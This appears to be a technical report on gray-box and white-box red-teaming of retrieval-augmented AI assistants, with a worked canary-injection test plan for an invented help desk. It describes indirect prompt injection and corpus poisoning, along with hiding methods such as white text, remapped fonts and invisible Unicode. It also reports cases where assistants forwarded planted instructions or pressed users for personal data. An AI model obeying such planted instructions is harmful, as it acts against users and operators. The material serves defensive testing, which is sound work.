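# Gray-box and white-box red-teaming of AI systems that retrieve outside content: ingestion paths and retrieval by embedding similarity

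## How outside content reaches a model, and what a tester can see

A large language model on its own can draw only on its training data and the text in its prompt. A company that wants answers about last week's contracts or its own returns policy therefore pairs the model with a search system. When a question comes in, the search system fetches stored texts that look related and places them in the prompt with the question. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and the collection of stored texts the corpus. A research team at Facebook introduced RAG in 2020, and *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of its rapid growth to early 2024.

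The security problem is inherent in the design because much of the text a company wants its assistant to use comes from other people, such as customers' tickets, suppliers' emails and web pages edited by strangers. Anyone who writes one of these texts may get their words into a prompt triggered by someone else's question. Red-teaming means attacking a system in a structured way to find weaknesses of this kind. Gray-box red-teamers can see some of the system's internals, and white-box red-teamers can see all of them.

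### One document, from upload to answer

Suppose a customer attaches a PDF to a support ticket. The ticket software receives the file and may check its type, size or sender. A parser then extracts the text, which may differ from what a person sees on the page. For example, a browser doesn't display comments in a web page's source, but a parser that keeps comments will pass them on.

Next, software splits the text into chunks, which the system later searches. Mu and colleagues describe a trade-off in chunk size, since large chunks obscure the central idea and small ones break up the meaning. Chunking also matters when testing a planted document, because a sentence written to rank highly and a sentence written to influence the model may end up in different chunks, and the system might retrieve only one of them.

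An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. An index stores the lists along with pointers to the chunks. When a user asks a question, the system embeds the question too, sometimes with a second encoder trained jointly with the one for stored texts, and the retriever ranks the chunks by how close their lists lie to the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

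$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1. If a toy embedding has two numbers and the question is at (3, 4), a chunk at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and a chunk at (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.6. A chunk at (6, 8) scores 1, because only direction counts. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Some systems use the dot product or the Euclidean distance instead. If the embedding model scales every vector to length 1, all three measures rank chunks the same way, because then $\|u-v\|^2 = 2-2\cos(u,v)$.

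The retriever keeps the $k$ highest-ranked chunks, called the top-k. A planted chunk is retrieved exactly when fewer than $k$ other chunks score higher (ignoring ties), so no fixed score guarantees retrieval. A similarity of 0.6 may be enough in a corpus with little on the topic but fall far short in one with fifty good answers to the same question. An outsider who cannot read the corpus does not know what score is needed. If a tester plants a text in a toy corpus of ten documents, the score needed will be far too low to be realistic.

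Older search engines compare words rather than meanings, and many RAG systems still do so alongside the embeddings. The standard keyword formula is BM25, which scores a text $D$ for a question $Q$ as

$$\text{BM25}(D,Q)=\sum_{t\in Q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,D)$ counts how often the word $t$ occurs in the text, and $\text{IDF}(t)$ grows as fewer texts in the corpus contain the word, so a part number counts for more than "the". The constant $k_1$ (unrelated to the $k$ of top-k) limits how much repeating a word can raise the score, and $b$ sets how heavily the formula penalises texts longer than the average length $L$. Hybrid search runs keyword and embedding search together and merges the results; Mu and colleagues call it the mainstream approach. A tester who measures only embedding similarity can therefore overestimate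 or underestimate how likely a hybrid system is to retrieve a text.

Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that compares each shortlisted chunk with the question more closely and reorders the list. Software then combines the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the selected chunks and the user's question into one prompt, which the language model reads as a single stretch of text. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many of the security weaknesses of such applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, where a database runs a command that somebody typed into a form field.

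### Who can write to which source

When a user asks an assistant to open a message or fetch a page, the text goes straight into the context without being ranked against a corpus. An "ingestion path" is any route by which content from outside the prompt reaches the corpus or the context. A typical business assistant has most of the following paths.

| Ingestion path | Who can write to it | Route to the model |
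|---|---|---|
| Uploaded files | Users, and whoever wrote the files they pass on | Index, or straight into the context |
| Synced wikis and shared drives | Anyone with edit rights, including contractors; on an open wiki, the public | Index |
| Support tickets, product reviews, web forms | Any customer, often anyone at all | Index |
| Email | Anyone who has the address | Index, or straight in when the assistant opens the message |
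| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone the site lets post or edit | Search engine, or a direct fetch |
| Code and its documentation | Maintainers of the company's code and of every package it imports | Index, or the open files in an editor |
| Tool results and messages from other agents | Whoever controls the data behind the tool or agent | Straight into the context |
| Saved memory | The assistant, drawing on what it has already read | Recalled in later sessions |

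Tickets, forms and inboxes deserve particular attention because they are meant to accept text from outsiders, so an attacker doesn't need to break in. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives reviews and tickets as examples of legitimate channels that feed a knowledge base, and notes that a filter on the user's question does not check the planted text. One document can also affect every user whose question retrieves it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences, treats anyone who can edit a shared wiki page or upload to a crowd-sourced corpus as the realistic attacker. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier estimate, which it describes as conservative, that a malicious editor could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, even though Wikipedia is heavily policed.

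Operators often respond by labelling sources as trusted or untrusted, for example by trusting email from colleagues but not from strangers. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) includes this label among nine dimensions on which injection attacks differ, but cautions that a trusted label does not make content benign, because an insider or a hijacked account can also write to a trusted source. An assistant with memory may also save a rule from an outsider's email and retrieve it in a later session as trusted guidance, with no record of its origin. The entries in the table's middle column therefore need to be traced back to whoever first wrote the content, since looking only at the last system that held it may identify the wrong source.

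### Planted orders and planted falsehoods

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content that a model will read, instead of typing them to the model as its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and gave the first demonstrations. Its delivery routes already cover much of the table above: web pages found by search, emails, imported code, personal files and documentation, and text that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chat.

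Researchers built mock assistants on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, reading pages, handling email and keeping notes. In one run, the assistant read an email containing planted instructions and forwarded them to everyone in the address book. In another, it saved part of the planted text to its notes. After a reset, a user asked it to read the notes back, and it followed the same instructions again. The researchers also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the browser. When they hid instructions in the page's source, the chatbot tried to persuade the user to reveal their real name. Injections into GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, were much less effective when the surrounding program was large.

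These experiments show that a model can act on instructions in fetched material, but they provide little evidence of how often it does. Greshake and colleagues report no success rates and leave that measurement to later work. They also did not test whether a search would find the planted text. The mock tools returned prepared content, and the Bing tests used local files opened in the browser, because the team did not want to put live injections on the public web.

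Corpus poisoning means adding texts to a corpus so that the system retrieves them for questions they should not answer. The texts may contain instructions, but they don't have to. In the attack by Zou and colleagues, the attacker picks a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false answer, such as Tim Cook, then plants passages that lead the model to that answer. These passages contain no instructions, only bad evidence, which the model uses as it was designed to use any retrieved text.

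NIST's taxonomy lists this attack under indirect prompt injection, as "knowledge base poisoning", so the heading alone doesn't tell a reader whether an attack plants false statements or commands. A filter that looks for commands in retrieved text will miss a false but ordinary sentence about a chief executive. A tester also has to look for different symptoms, a wrong answer if the planted text is a false statement and an unrequested action or output if it is a command.

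Spotting a command is also difficult because it depends on the user's task. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues give the example of a document with a line telling the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, the line is content to describe, and an assistant that sends the report has been hijacked. If the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, the same line is a legitimate command. A test case therefore has a right answer only once the tester has specified the planted text, the user's task and the system's policy on sources.

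### What "white-box" and "black-box" refer to

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including the training data, architecture and hyperparameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to send queries. Gray-box covers the range between them, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. White-box assumptions are very strong, but they justify these as a way to test a system against the worst case and to evaluate defences. They classify attackers' capabilities separately from their knowledge. One capability is "resource control", the power to alter documents or web pages that a model will take in at runtime. Someone who files a support ticket may have this capability while knowing nothing about the system.

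The definitions speak of "the ML system" as one object, and a RAG pipeline is several. A tester may hold the embedding model's weights and have no view at all of the language model. So a statement of access has to go component by component, roughly like this:

| Component | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | Submit files and watch the answers | See the extracted text | Read and run the code |
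| Embedding model | No contact except through the assistant | Send texts and receive their vectors | Read the weights and compute gradients |
| Index | See at most the sources an answer cites | See ranked results and scores for chosen questions | Read every chunk and setting |
| Language model | Chat with the assistant | See the assembled prompt or output probabilities | Read the weights and compute gradients |

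Gradients show how each small change to an input would change the score, so the tester has to guess much less. Logs can cover any stage in the table, and a tester who can read them has gray-box access to each stage they record. An operator can usually grant this access without sharing any model weights.

Published papers use "white-box" and "black-box" differently. Zou and colleagues call their attacker white-box when the attacker can read the retriever's parameters, even though that attacker cannot read the corpus or query the language model. Their black-box attacker cannot query the retriever either. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, use "black-box" for an attacker who can send any text to the embedding model's API and get its vector back. The attacker can use these vectors to compute how well a draft scores against a question and keep revising it,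 so the setting is better described as gray-box access to the embedding model. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, makes a similar distinction. Its black-box attacker sees which texts the retriever returns but no embeddings, and it uses "gray-box" for settings that grant limited extra information.

Other papers use "gray-box" and "black-box" differently. *Joint-GCG* (2025) describes access to the *corpus* as gray-box when the attacker can insert documents but cannot change or delete existing ones. It also uses the term when the attacker prepares a text on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the one in the target system. *MIRAGE* (2025) uses "black-box" in a strict sense, in which the attacker does not know the corpus, the retriever, the language model or the system prompt, and may insert only one document. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes its setting as "black-box with respect to the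 victim RAG components, not as knowledge-free", since the attacker knows the target questions in advance and has a language model to write with. Two success rates labeled "black-box" may therefore be barely comparable.

Researchers also disagree about whether white-box attacks on the retriever are realistic. *TriShieldRAG* leaves them untested and describes the access they require as far beyond what a black-box attacker needs. Zou and colleagues point out that ChatRTX, Nvidia's RAG product, uses by default an embedding model that anyone can download. They seem to be right, at least for systems built on open models, where the only secret is the model's name and a line in a configuration file or job advertisement can reveal it. *TriShieldRAG*'s objection is stronger where the operator rents a closed embedding service or has fine-tuned its own model.

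### The three-stage chain

For a planted document to do anything through a retrieval system, the system must admit it to the corpus with its text intact, the retriever must fetch it for somebody's question, and the model must act on it or believe it. The rule for conditional probabilities gives

$$P(\text{effect})=P(\text{admitted})\times P(\text{retrieved, if admitted})\times P(\text{followed, if retrieved})$$

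Each term is conditional on the one before, so the stages need not be independent. On a path that bypasses the index, the middle term becomes the chance that the assistant opens the item.

Suppose a hypothetical ticket system admits 90% of planted documents, an admitted document makes the top-k for 5% of the relevant questions, and the model follows a retrieved document half the time. The attack then succeeds on about 2% of relevant questions (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5). If the attacker learns to write documents that the retriever fetches 95% of the time, the success rate rises to about 43% with the same intake checks and the same model.

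Much early testing skipped the middle term, retrieval. Chang, Bao and colleagues describe experiments that put the malicious text in the latest email and had the user ask about the latest email, filled a corpus with one malicious text, or required the user's question to contain special trigger words. When Chang's team placed ordinary, unoptimised malicious texts in 11 standard search collections and asked natural questions, the retriever never returned them. An experiment that starts with the text already in the prompt measures only the last term of the product, and anyone who reads the result as the risk to a deployed system implicitly assumes the other two terms equal 1.

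Later work increasingly treats the stages separately. Zou and colleagues derive a retrieval condition and a generation condition and write a separate piece of text for each. The retrieval text gets the document into the top-k, and the payload is meant to influence the model. *MIRAGE* scores retrieval success and generation success separately. Admission gets much less attention. *ToxicRAG* assumes the attacker can add documents and treats whether a real deployment would allow that as out of scope, and most of the experiments above likewise start with the document already in the corpus. A tester will therefore usually have to measure the first term, admission, on the actual system.

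A test that looks only at the final answer cannot recover the separate terms. Consider three imaginary systems that produce the same result:

| System | Admitted | Retrieved | Followed | Effect | Effect if retrieval rises to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted texts rank poorly | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.25% | 43% |
| Intake rejects most of them | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 2.25% | 2.4% |
| Model mostly ignores them | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.25% | 4.3% |

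From the outside, a tester can't tell these systems apart. Even twenty independent trials would show no effect about 63% of the time, and the tester would probably report that the assistant had resisted the attack. In the system where planted texts rank poorly, that report would be wrong, because the test document was badly matched to the questions and a better-matched one would often get through.

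Repeating the question does not help much either, because the trials are often not independent. If the parser dropped the planted paragraph at the start, the model never sees it, so even a thousand clean answers are evidence about the parser and not about the model.

The terms also depend on one another. Zou and colleagues note that a text identical to the target question would be retrieved but might not change the answer, so wording that raises the middle term can lower the last one. The tester therefore has to measure all the terms on the same document, which requires seeing the extracted text, the stored chunk, the ranked list with its scores, and the prompt as the model received it.

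## How testers work through each path

Much of the public guidance for this kind of testing comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that works on software security, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Both describe in some detail what an attacker might do to a retrieval system but are less specific about measurement, so a tester who wants to know which stage stopped an attack has to design much of the experiment.

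### What the published guides ask for

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* comes closest to a catalogue of tests. Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, dates version 1.0 to November 2025. The guide has 32 tests: 14 for applications, seven for models, six for infrastructure and five for data. Two of the application tests directly concern planted documents: AITG-APP-02 covers indirect prompt injection, and AITG-APP-08 covers embedding manipulation. An attack through a corpus involves both techniques, so a tester should run both tests with the same document.

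OWASP's red-teaming guidance is broader. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, which OWASP (2025) announced in January 2025, offers a risk-based method covering problems that range from flaws in the model to faults in how a company has connected it to other systems. In 2026, OWASP followed it with a *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, which contains what OWASP calls an eight-phase methodology. On July 1, NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described it as newly released and open for public comment.

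OWASP's *AI security testing* leaves out conventional penetration testing because other resources already cover it. That division is sensible, but in a RAG system, ordinary software such as upload checks and PDF parsers determines what text the model reads. An AI red team and a conventional one can easily each assume that the other has tested these components. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) describes an audit that covered both the AI and the conventional software. The firm found four issues in an open-source RAG chatbot, with possible effects including poisoned answers, inaccurate document ingestion and denial of service.

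OWASP's top-ten list of risks for applications built on language models includes *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. This entry covers five risks: data poisoning, unauthorised access, leaks between groups that share a database, reconstruction of source text from its embedding, and unwanted changes in the model's behaviour. OWASP recommends access controls on the vector database, validation and review of incoming data, and detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter.

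One of OWASP's scenarios is a résumé containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, for a screening system to recommend the candidate. OWASP suggests using extraction tools that "ignore formatting and detect hidden content". These aims conflict because an extractor that ignores formatting passes white text on as ordinary text, and detecting that the text was white requires the formatting. OWASP's advice to accept data only from trusted and verified sources is also hard to apply to a ticket form, which is meant to take text from strangers.

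OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list on August 3. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* puts vector and embedding weaknesses ninth, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* describes the entry's scope as unchanged. The drop from eighth place is weak evidence about the risk to any particular system. According to Invicti, a security vendor, the ranking is still based mainly on a community vote, which OWASP now checks against 6,639 classified incidents from public vulnerability databases.

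The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attackers' techniques, has separate entries for the steps of a corpus-poisoning attack. In "Gather RAG-Indexed Targets", the attacker finds out which sources the system indexes, either from public documentation or by questioning the assistant and watching for references. "Retrieval Content Crafting" is writing text that users' questions will retrieve. "RAG Poisoning" is getting malicious text, either false information or instructions, into the indexed data. Another entry, "Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application", is a useful checklist of paths because it lists email, shared drives, ticketing systems and text inside images as ways in.

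ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" as shown to work in research, "Demonstrated" as effective in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" as used by an attacker in a real incident. All four entries above are labeled "Demonstrated". Because the labels record only the kind of evidence, a tester can't use them to estimate how often an attack works.

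The OWASP entry on vectors and these ATLAS entries don't specify how many documents to plant, how many questions to ask, what result counts as a pass, or where in the pipeline to measure.

### What the open tools measure

Testing tools make some of these choices for the tester, and they differ in where they insert the planted text. Nvidia's scanner garak, as of its 2025 releases, has "latent injection" probes that put an instruction inside a document such as a résumé and send the document to the model as part of the prompt. This measures whether the model obeys the instruction, but the probe text never passes through the operator's parser or competes for a place in the top-k results.

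In the same period, Microsoft's toolkit PyRIT had a workflow for what Microsoft calls cross-domain prompt injection. It places text where the application will read it, such as in cloud storage, triggers the application to process the text, and scores the response. This can run the real ingestion code, but the test skips ranking if the trigger specifies which file to open.

The third tool, promptfoo, offered both approaches. Its indirect-injection plugin puts the hostile text into a part of the prompt that stands for outside content. A separate command writes poisoned versions of the tester's own documents, which the tester loads into the knowledge base before asking questions. Webster's *RAG Data Poisoning*, promptfoo's introduction to the subject, describes the threat as corruption of the documents a system relies on. Only the second approach tests that, and the tester still needs the retriever's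 log to interpret a harmless answer.

These tools change often, so the installed version's behavior is worth checking. After a run, the tester can search the index for the tool's text. If the text isn't there, the run did not test retrieval from the corpus.

### A plan for an invented help desk

Suppose a company that sells office printers has an assistant for its support staff. It answers from customers' tickets and uploaded PDFs, an internal wiki that syncs every night, and a shared inbox. All four paths feed one index of 40,000 chunks, and the retriever passes the top five to the model. The testers have gray-box access, with logs from every stage but no model weights.

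The team that runs the assistant may not own the ticket software, the wiki or the mail server, so the testers need written permission from the owner of each. The permission should list the accounts, the dates, the texts the testers will plant, the actions they will not attempt, and a person who can stop the test. They should also check the terms of any outside service in the pipeline, such as a hosted model. The company's security monitoring team should get a copy of the planted texts, or it may spend time investigating them.

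**Isolation.** Planted text can reach people outside the test. MITRE warns that prompts planted through a public-facing application may persist for a long time and affect multiple users and other AI tools in the organisation. In a shared chat channel, one person's message can also change how an agent responds to everyone else.

Testing is safest on a separate copy of the whole pipeline, including the full corpus. Because that copy contains real customers' data, it needs the same access controls as the original. The testers replace any tool that sends email, issues refunds or changes records with a dummy that only logs the request.

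If the company can't make a copy, it can restrict the planted texts so that only test accounts can retrieve them. Those accounts must also search the ordinary corpus, so that the planted texts compete with ordinary documents. Before planting any instructions, the testers should add a harmless note under the same restriction and check that an ordinary account can't retrieve it. OWASP warns that data can leak between groups that share a vector database, and test data could leak in the same way.

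The testers plant a canary instruction, which is a harmless order whose effect is easy to spot. They write a short, plausible note about clearing a paper jam, and in it they ask the assistant to end its answer with a code. They give the code in two halves and ask the assistant to join them. An assistant that only quotes or describes the note will not print the joined code, so seeing that code in the answer is good evidence that the model followed the instruction.

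The note sent through each path has its own code but otherwise the same wording. The testers submit the ticket through the public form, upload the PDF as a customer would, edit the wiki from the least privileged account that can do so, and send the email from an outside address. If they wrote the note directly into the index, they would skip the admission stage. All four notes use plain visible text. Tests of hidden text, images and unusual file structures belong with the parser experiments.

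The testers plant the notes one path at a time, because four near-identical notes would compete for the top five places. They also wait for each source to finish indexing. If they edit the wiki in the afternoon and ask their questions before the nightly sync, they will get 50 zeros simply because the note is not yet in the index.

A colleague who hasn't seen the note picks 50 different questions about paper jams from the assistant's past logs. If the note's author picked them, their wording might match the note more closely than it would in ordinary use. The questions are all about paper jams because the note would rarely be retrieved for questions about invoices, so a retrieval rate across all topics would mostly reflect how common paper-jam questions are.

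The testers first ask all 50 questions with nothing planted, to confirm that the codes never appear by chance. They also record the score of the fifth-ranked chunk, which the planted note will have to beat. They then turn off or clear any answer cache. Otherwise the system may return a stored answer from this first run, and the testers would mistake it for resistance to the attack.

For each path, the testers ask the same 50 questions at the assistant's normal settings. They ask each question in a new session with empty memory, because a canary that the assistant saved to memory during question 3 could otherwise affect question 4. They record once per document whether the instruction survived parsing and reached the index. For each question, they record whether the chunk entered the top five and whether the code appeared in the answer.

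To check the index, the testers also search for the planted note's own text, which should appear at or near the top of the results. If it doesn't, they should look for an indexing fault before drawing conclusions from the 50 questions.

The control bypasses the parser and the retriever. The testers put the original note directly into the prompt, where the highest-ranked chunk would normally go, and ask the same 50 questions. This estimates how often the model would follow the note if it always arrived intact. The plan takes 450 runs, with 50 before planting, 200 through the four paths and 200 controls.

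### Finding the stage that failed

The invented results are as follows.

| Path | Instruction survived parsing | Note in the index | Entered the top five | Model obeyed | Model obeyed in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket form | Yes | Yes | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Uploaded PDF | No | Yes, without the instruction | 29 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Synced wiki | Yes | Yes | 41 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
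| Inbound email | Yes | Yes | 30 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

When the same note reached the model intact in the controls, the model obeyed it about two-thirds of the time. The three paths other than the wiki are therefore probably not safe, because something other than the model's own resistance prevented the attack in each case. Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that only the wiki is vulnerable.

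Retrieval limited the attack on the ticket path. The same note ranked far lower as a ticket than as a wiki page, although both were in the same index, because the ticket software had joined the note to form fields and standard replies. The embedding of the combined text was further from the questions. The 4% retrieval rate is therefore specific to this note in this template. If a better-matched ticket entered the top five as often as the wiki page did (82%) and the model followed its instructions as often as in the ticket control (68%), the attack would succeed on about 56% of these questions.

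In the PDF, the instruction happened to be at the bottom of the page, so the parser discarded it as a footer. The rest of the note ranked in the top five 29 times. A tester who checked the ranked list but not the extracted text would count those as 29 cases in which the model resisted the instruction, although the instruction never reached it. The parser's removal of footers is not a dependable defence, because an instruction higher on the page might survive.

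The email result is the strangest, because the instruction was in the index and its chunk entered the top five 30 times. The testers need to read the final prompts, where they find that the software cut off the instruction when it shortened each email before adding it. If the prompts had contained the whole note, the testers would have looked at its position, the chunks around it and any label such as "external email". They could then have added those features to the control one at a time until the model stopped obeying.

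The note got through every stage of the wiki path. The model followed it on 27 of the 41 questions that retrieved it, or 66%, close to the 70% in the control. The company could therefore restrict who can edit the pages the assistant indexes, or try to make the model less likely to follow retrieved instructions, which would help on all four paths.

If the controls had also produced zeros, the testers would have learned only that this model ignores this canary, not how it responds to other instructions. A model might print a harmless code but refuse to forward someone's email, or it might refuse to print an odd-looking code but carry out a request that fits the user's task. A second round should therefore use instructions closer to the actions the company is worried about, with dummy tools to intercept any calls.

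Planted falsehoods and delayed instructions need their own measurements. To test for planted falsehoods, the testers can replace the instruction with an invented fact, such as a warranty period for a printer that doesn't exist, and check whether the assistant repeats it. MITRE lists delayed instructions that wait for a later event, such as the user's next message. A test that ends after one answer will miss these, so some sessions need follow-up questions.

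### What zero successes in 50 can rule out

Three paths produced no successes in 50 questions. That does not mean that their true success rate is zero. If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of questions and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in 50 is $(1-p)^{50}$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{50}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 0.058$$

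A true success rate of up to about 5.8% is therefore compatible with the result at this level of confidence. On a help desk that answers 2,000 paper-jam questions a month, that would be about 116 successful attacks. Testers should say that the bound is one-sided, because the upper end of an exact two-sided 95% interval would be 7.1%. The same formula gives the bound for other numbers of trials.

| Trials, all without success | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
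|---|---|
| 2 | 77.6% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The first two rows apply to the help desk. The ticket entered the top five for only two questions, so its results are consistent with the model obeying up to 78% of retrieved tickets and provide almost no evidence that it resists them. The email entered the top five 30 times and the attack never succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 9.5%. That is far below the control rate of 68%, so the testers had good reason to suspect a fault between the retriever and the model.

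These bounds assume that the 50 questions are a fair sample of what users ask about paper jams. Asking one question 50 times would measure the randomness in the model's answers to that question, and the bound would not extend to other questions. Testers also shouldn't pool the 200 trials from the four paths, since the paths failed or succeeded for different reasons. If the company wants 95% confidence that all four bounds hold at once, a simple correction raises the bound for a path with no successes in 50 trials to 8.4%.

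A more serious limit is that the test used many questions but only one document per path. Fifty more questions about the same PDF would tighten the bound but wouldn't show whether a different page layout gets through. The testers need more layouts to learn about the parser and more notes to learn about retrieval. Even then, an attacker will choose the document that works best, so the average success rate over the testers' documents can be well below the rate a determined attacker would achieve.

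### Removing the planted texts

If the testers used a separate copy of the pipeline, they can clean up by deleting the copy and anything it exported. If they used the live system, they need a list of every place the planted text reached, which is much easier to keep during the test than to reconstruct afterwards. For each planted document, the list should include the source item, the extracted text, the identifiers of the stored chunks, and every session that retrieved them.

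The testers first delete the text at its source, because a sync job may otherwise import it again. They remove the ticket and its attachment, the wiki edit and the email, including copies in page histories and the mailbox's trash. They then check the index themselves, because some connectors add new documents but don't pass on deletions, and some vector databases only mark an entry as deleted until a later maintenance job removes it. If a hybrid system keeps separate keyword and embedding indexes, they check both.

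The *False RAG Entry Injection* technique in MITRE ATLAS makes this step harder. In this technique, part of an ordinary stored document imitates a separate retrieved document. The imitation has no entry of its own, so the operator can't delete it directly and has to remove or rewrite the document that contains it. Testers who try this technique should put the false entry in a document they created for the purpose, never in a real customer's ticket.

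Caches may hold the planted text's embedding, lists of search results or whole answers that contain the code. An agent's memory is harder to check because the assistant may have saved the instruction in its own words, so a search for the code will not find it. The testers should review everything that the test accounts' sessions wrote to memory, and restore the memory from before the test if they can. They should also review any summaries, draft replies and wiki pages that the assistant produced during those sessions.

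Audit logs are an exception. OWASP recommends retrieval logs that nobody can alter, and the canaries will stay in them permanently. The testers should give the codes and dates to whoever reviews the logs, and make sure no other AI system indexes the logs.

After the next full sync, the testers search the index for the codes and for the text of each note, then ask several of the original questions from both a test account and an ordinary one. They should also compare the ranked lists with the lists from before they planted the notes. If a planted note still appears, a copy has survived, and its chunk identifier should show which source it came from.

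## Experiments on file parsers and page loaders

At the hypothetical help desk, the parser discarded an instruction because it was in a PDF's footer. Real parsers also drop visible text, and they extract text that is invisible on the page. Researchers have measured both errors, often by planting marked strings in files and searching the parser's output for them.

### Why a page and its extracted text differ

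A PDF specifies which characters to draw, in what font, size and colour, and where on the page. A viewer follows these instructions, but a parser may only collect the characters, so white text on a white page, tiny text and text beyond the page's edge can come out as ordinary sentences. PDF also has a mode for invisible text, which scanning software uses to make scanned pages searchable, so a filter can't treat every use of it as an attack.

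Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are ZIP archives of linked XML files. A Word document's body is stored separately from its headers, footers and comments, so a parser that opens only the body will miss a footer that a human reader sees. In spreadsheets, most parsers return a cell's stored value rather than the value displayed. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a budget cell that stores 1,000,000 but appears as $1,000 because the sheet shows figures in thousands. PowerPoint files give coordinates for each text box but no reading order. On one of Li's slides, a person reads "Contractor indemnifies Client", but several common methods of ordering the boxes reverse the two parties.

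Besides comments, a web page's source can contain metadata and structured data that are meant for search engines and don't appear on the page. It can also contain ARIA labels and alternative text for images, both of which screen readers read aloud. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of real websites, found planted instructions in comments, metadata and structured data.

Fonts can make even visible text differ from what the file stores. A file stores each character as a code, and a table in the font links that code to a shape. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes fonts with altered tables, which display a stored instruction as something harmless, such as a copyright notice. In *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) checked such fonts against 60 antivirus products, and none detected them.

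Some Unicode characters have no visible shape. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 Unicode control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. It reports that 130 had no visible effect, though other software may display some of them. According to *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), the researcher Johann Rehberger used one range of such characters to pass hidden prompts to Microsoft Copilot.

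### Tests of parsers for PDF and Office files

*The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested five popular data loaders, the components that read files into a RAG system. It used 19 attack techniques on Word, HTML and PDF files. Some add text that people can't see, and others disguise the characters of text that people can still read. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. The paper also reports high success rates on six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants.

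The 74.4% is an average over the team's own list of techniques, so adding more techniques that every loader blocks would have lowered the figure without making the loaders safer. It also covers only what got through loading, so it doesn't measure the chance that a model acts on a planted file.

*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) is the largest collection for PDFs, with 29,322 generated files, of which 9,774 contain a hidden instruction. It shows how much worse a filter performs when it receives only the extracted text, without the positions, colours and other evidence of hiding. PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for prompt injection, caught 25% of the injected test files from their text alone. A detector that also used the PDF's structure caught 971 of 973 and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 clean files. The collection can't show how often parsers pass on hidden text, because it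 excludes files whose hidden text couldn't be extracted.

That detector had an easier task than it would in practice, because one program had generated all the files. A simple model based on word frequencies got a perfect score, but it relied partly on stock phrases that the program had added. When the researchers left one hiding method, acrostics, out of the training data, the structural detector ranked the injected file above its clean match in 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

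Two studies examined Office files in more detail. Li put canary strings in many of the places where a file can hold text and ran ten open-source parsers on the files. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, searched the format's specification for ways Microsoft Office and a parser could read the same file differently. They confirmed 21 such mechanisms and tested them on 13 tools. The last column below adds up their results by format, counting each mechanism once for every tool that handles the format.

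| Format | Hidden places that at least one parser extracted (Li) | Visible places that at least one parser dropped (Li) | Mechanism and tool pairs that exposed the planted text (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 4 | 8 | 31 of 72 (43%) |
| Excel | 5 | 3 | 76 of 96 (79%) |
| PowerPoint | 10 | 1 | 5 of 6 (83%) |

The PowerPoint percentage is based on a single mechanism. The gap between Word and Excel is better supported, and Liu and colleagues have a plausible explanation for it. Excel parsers mostly read the same grid of cells, including hidden ones, so changing parsers makes little difference, whereas Word parsers vary far more in which parts of a file they open.

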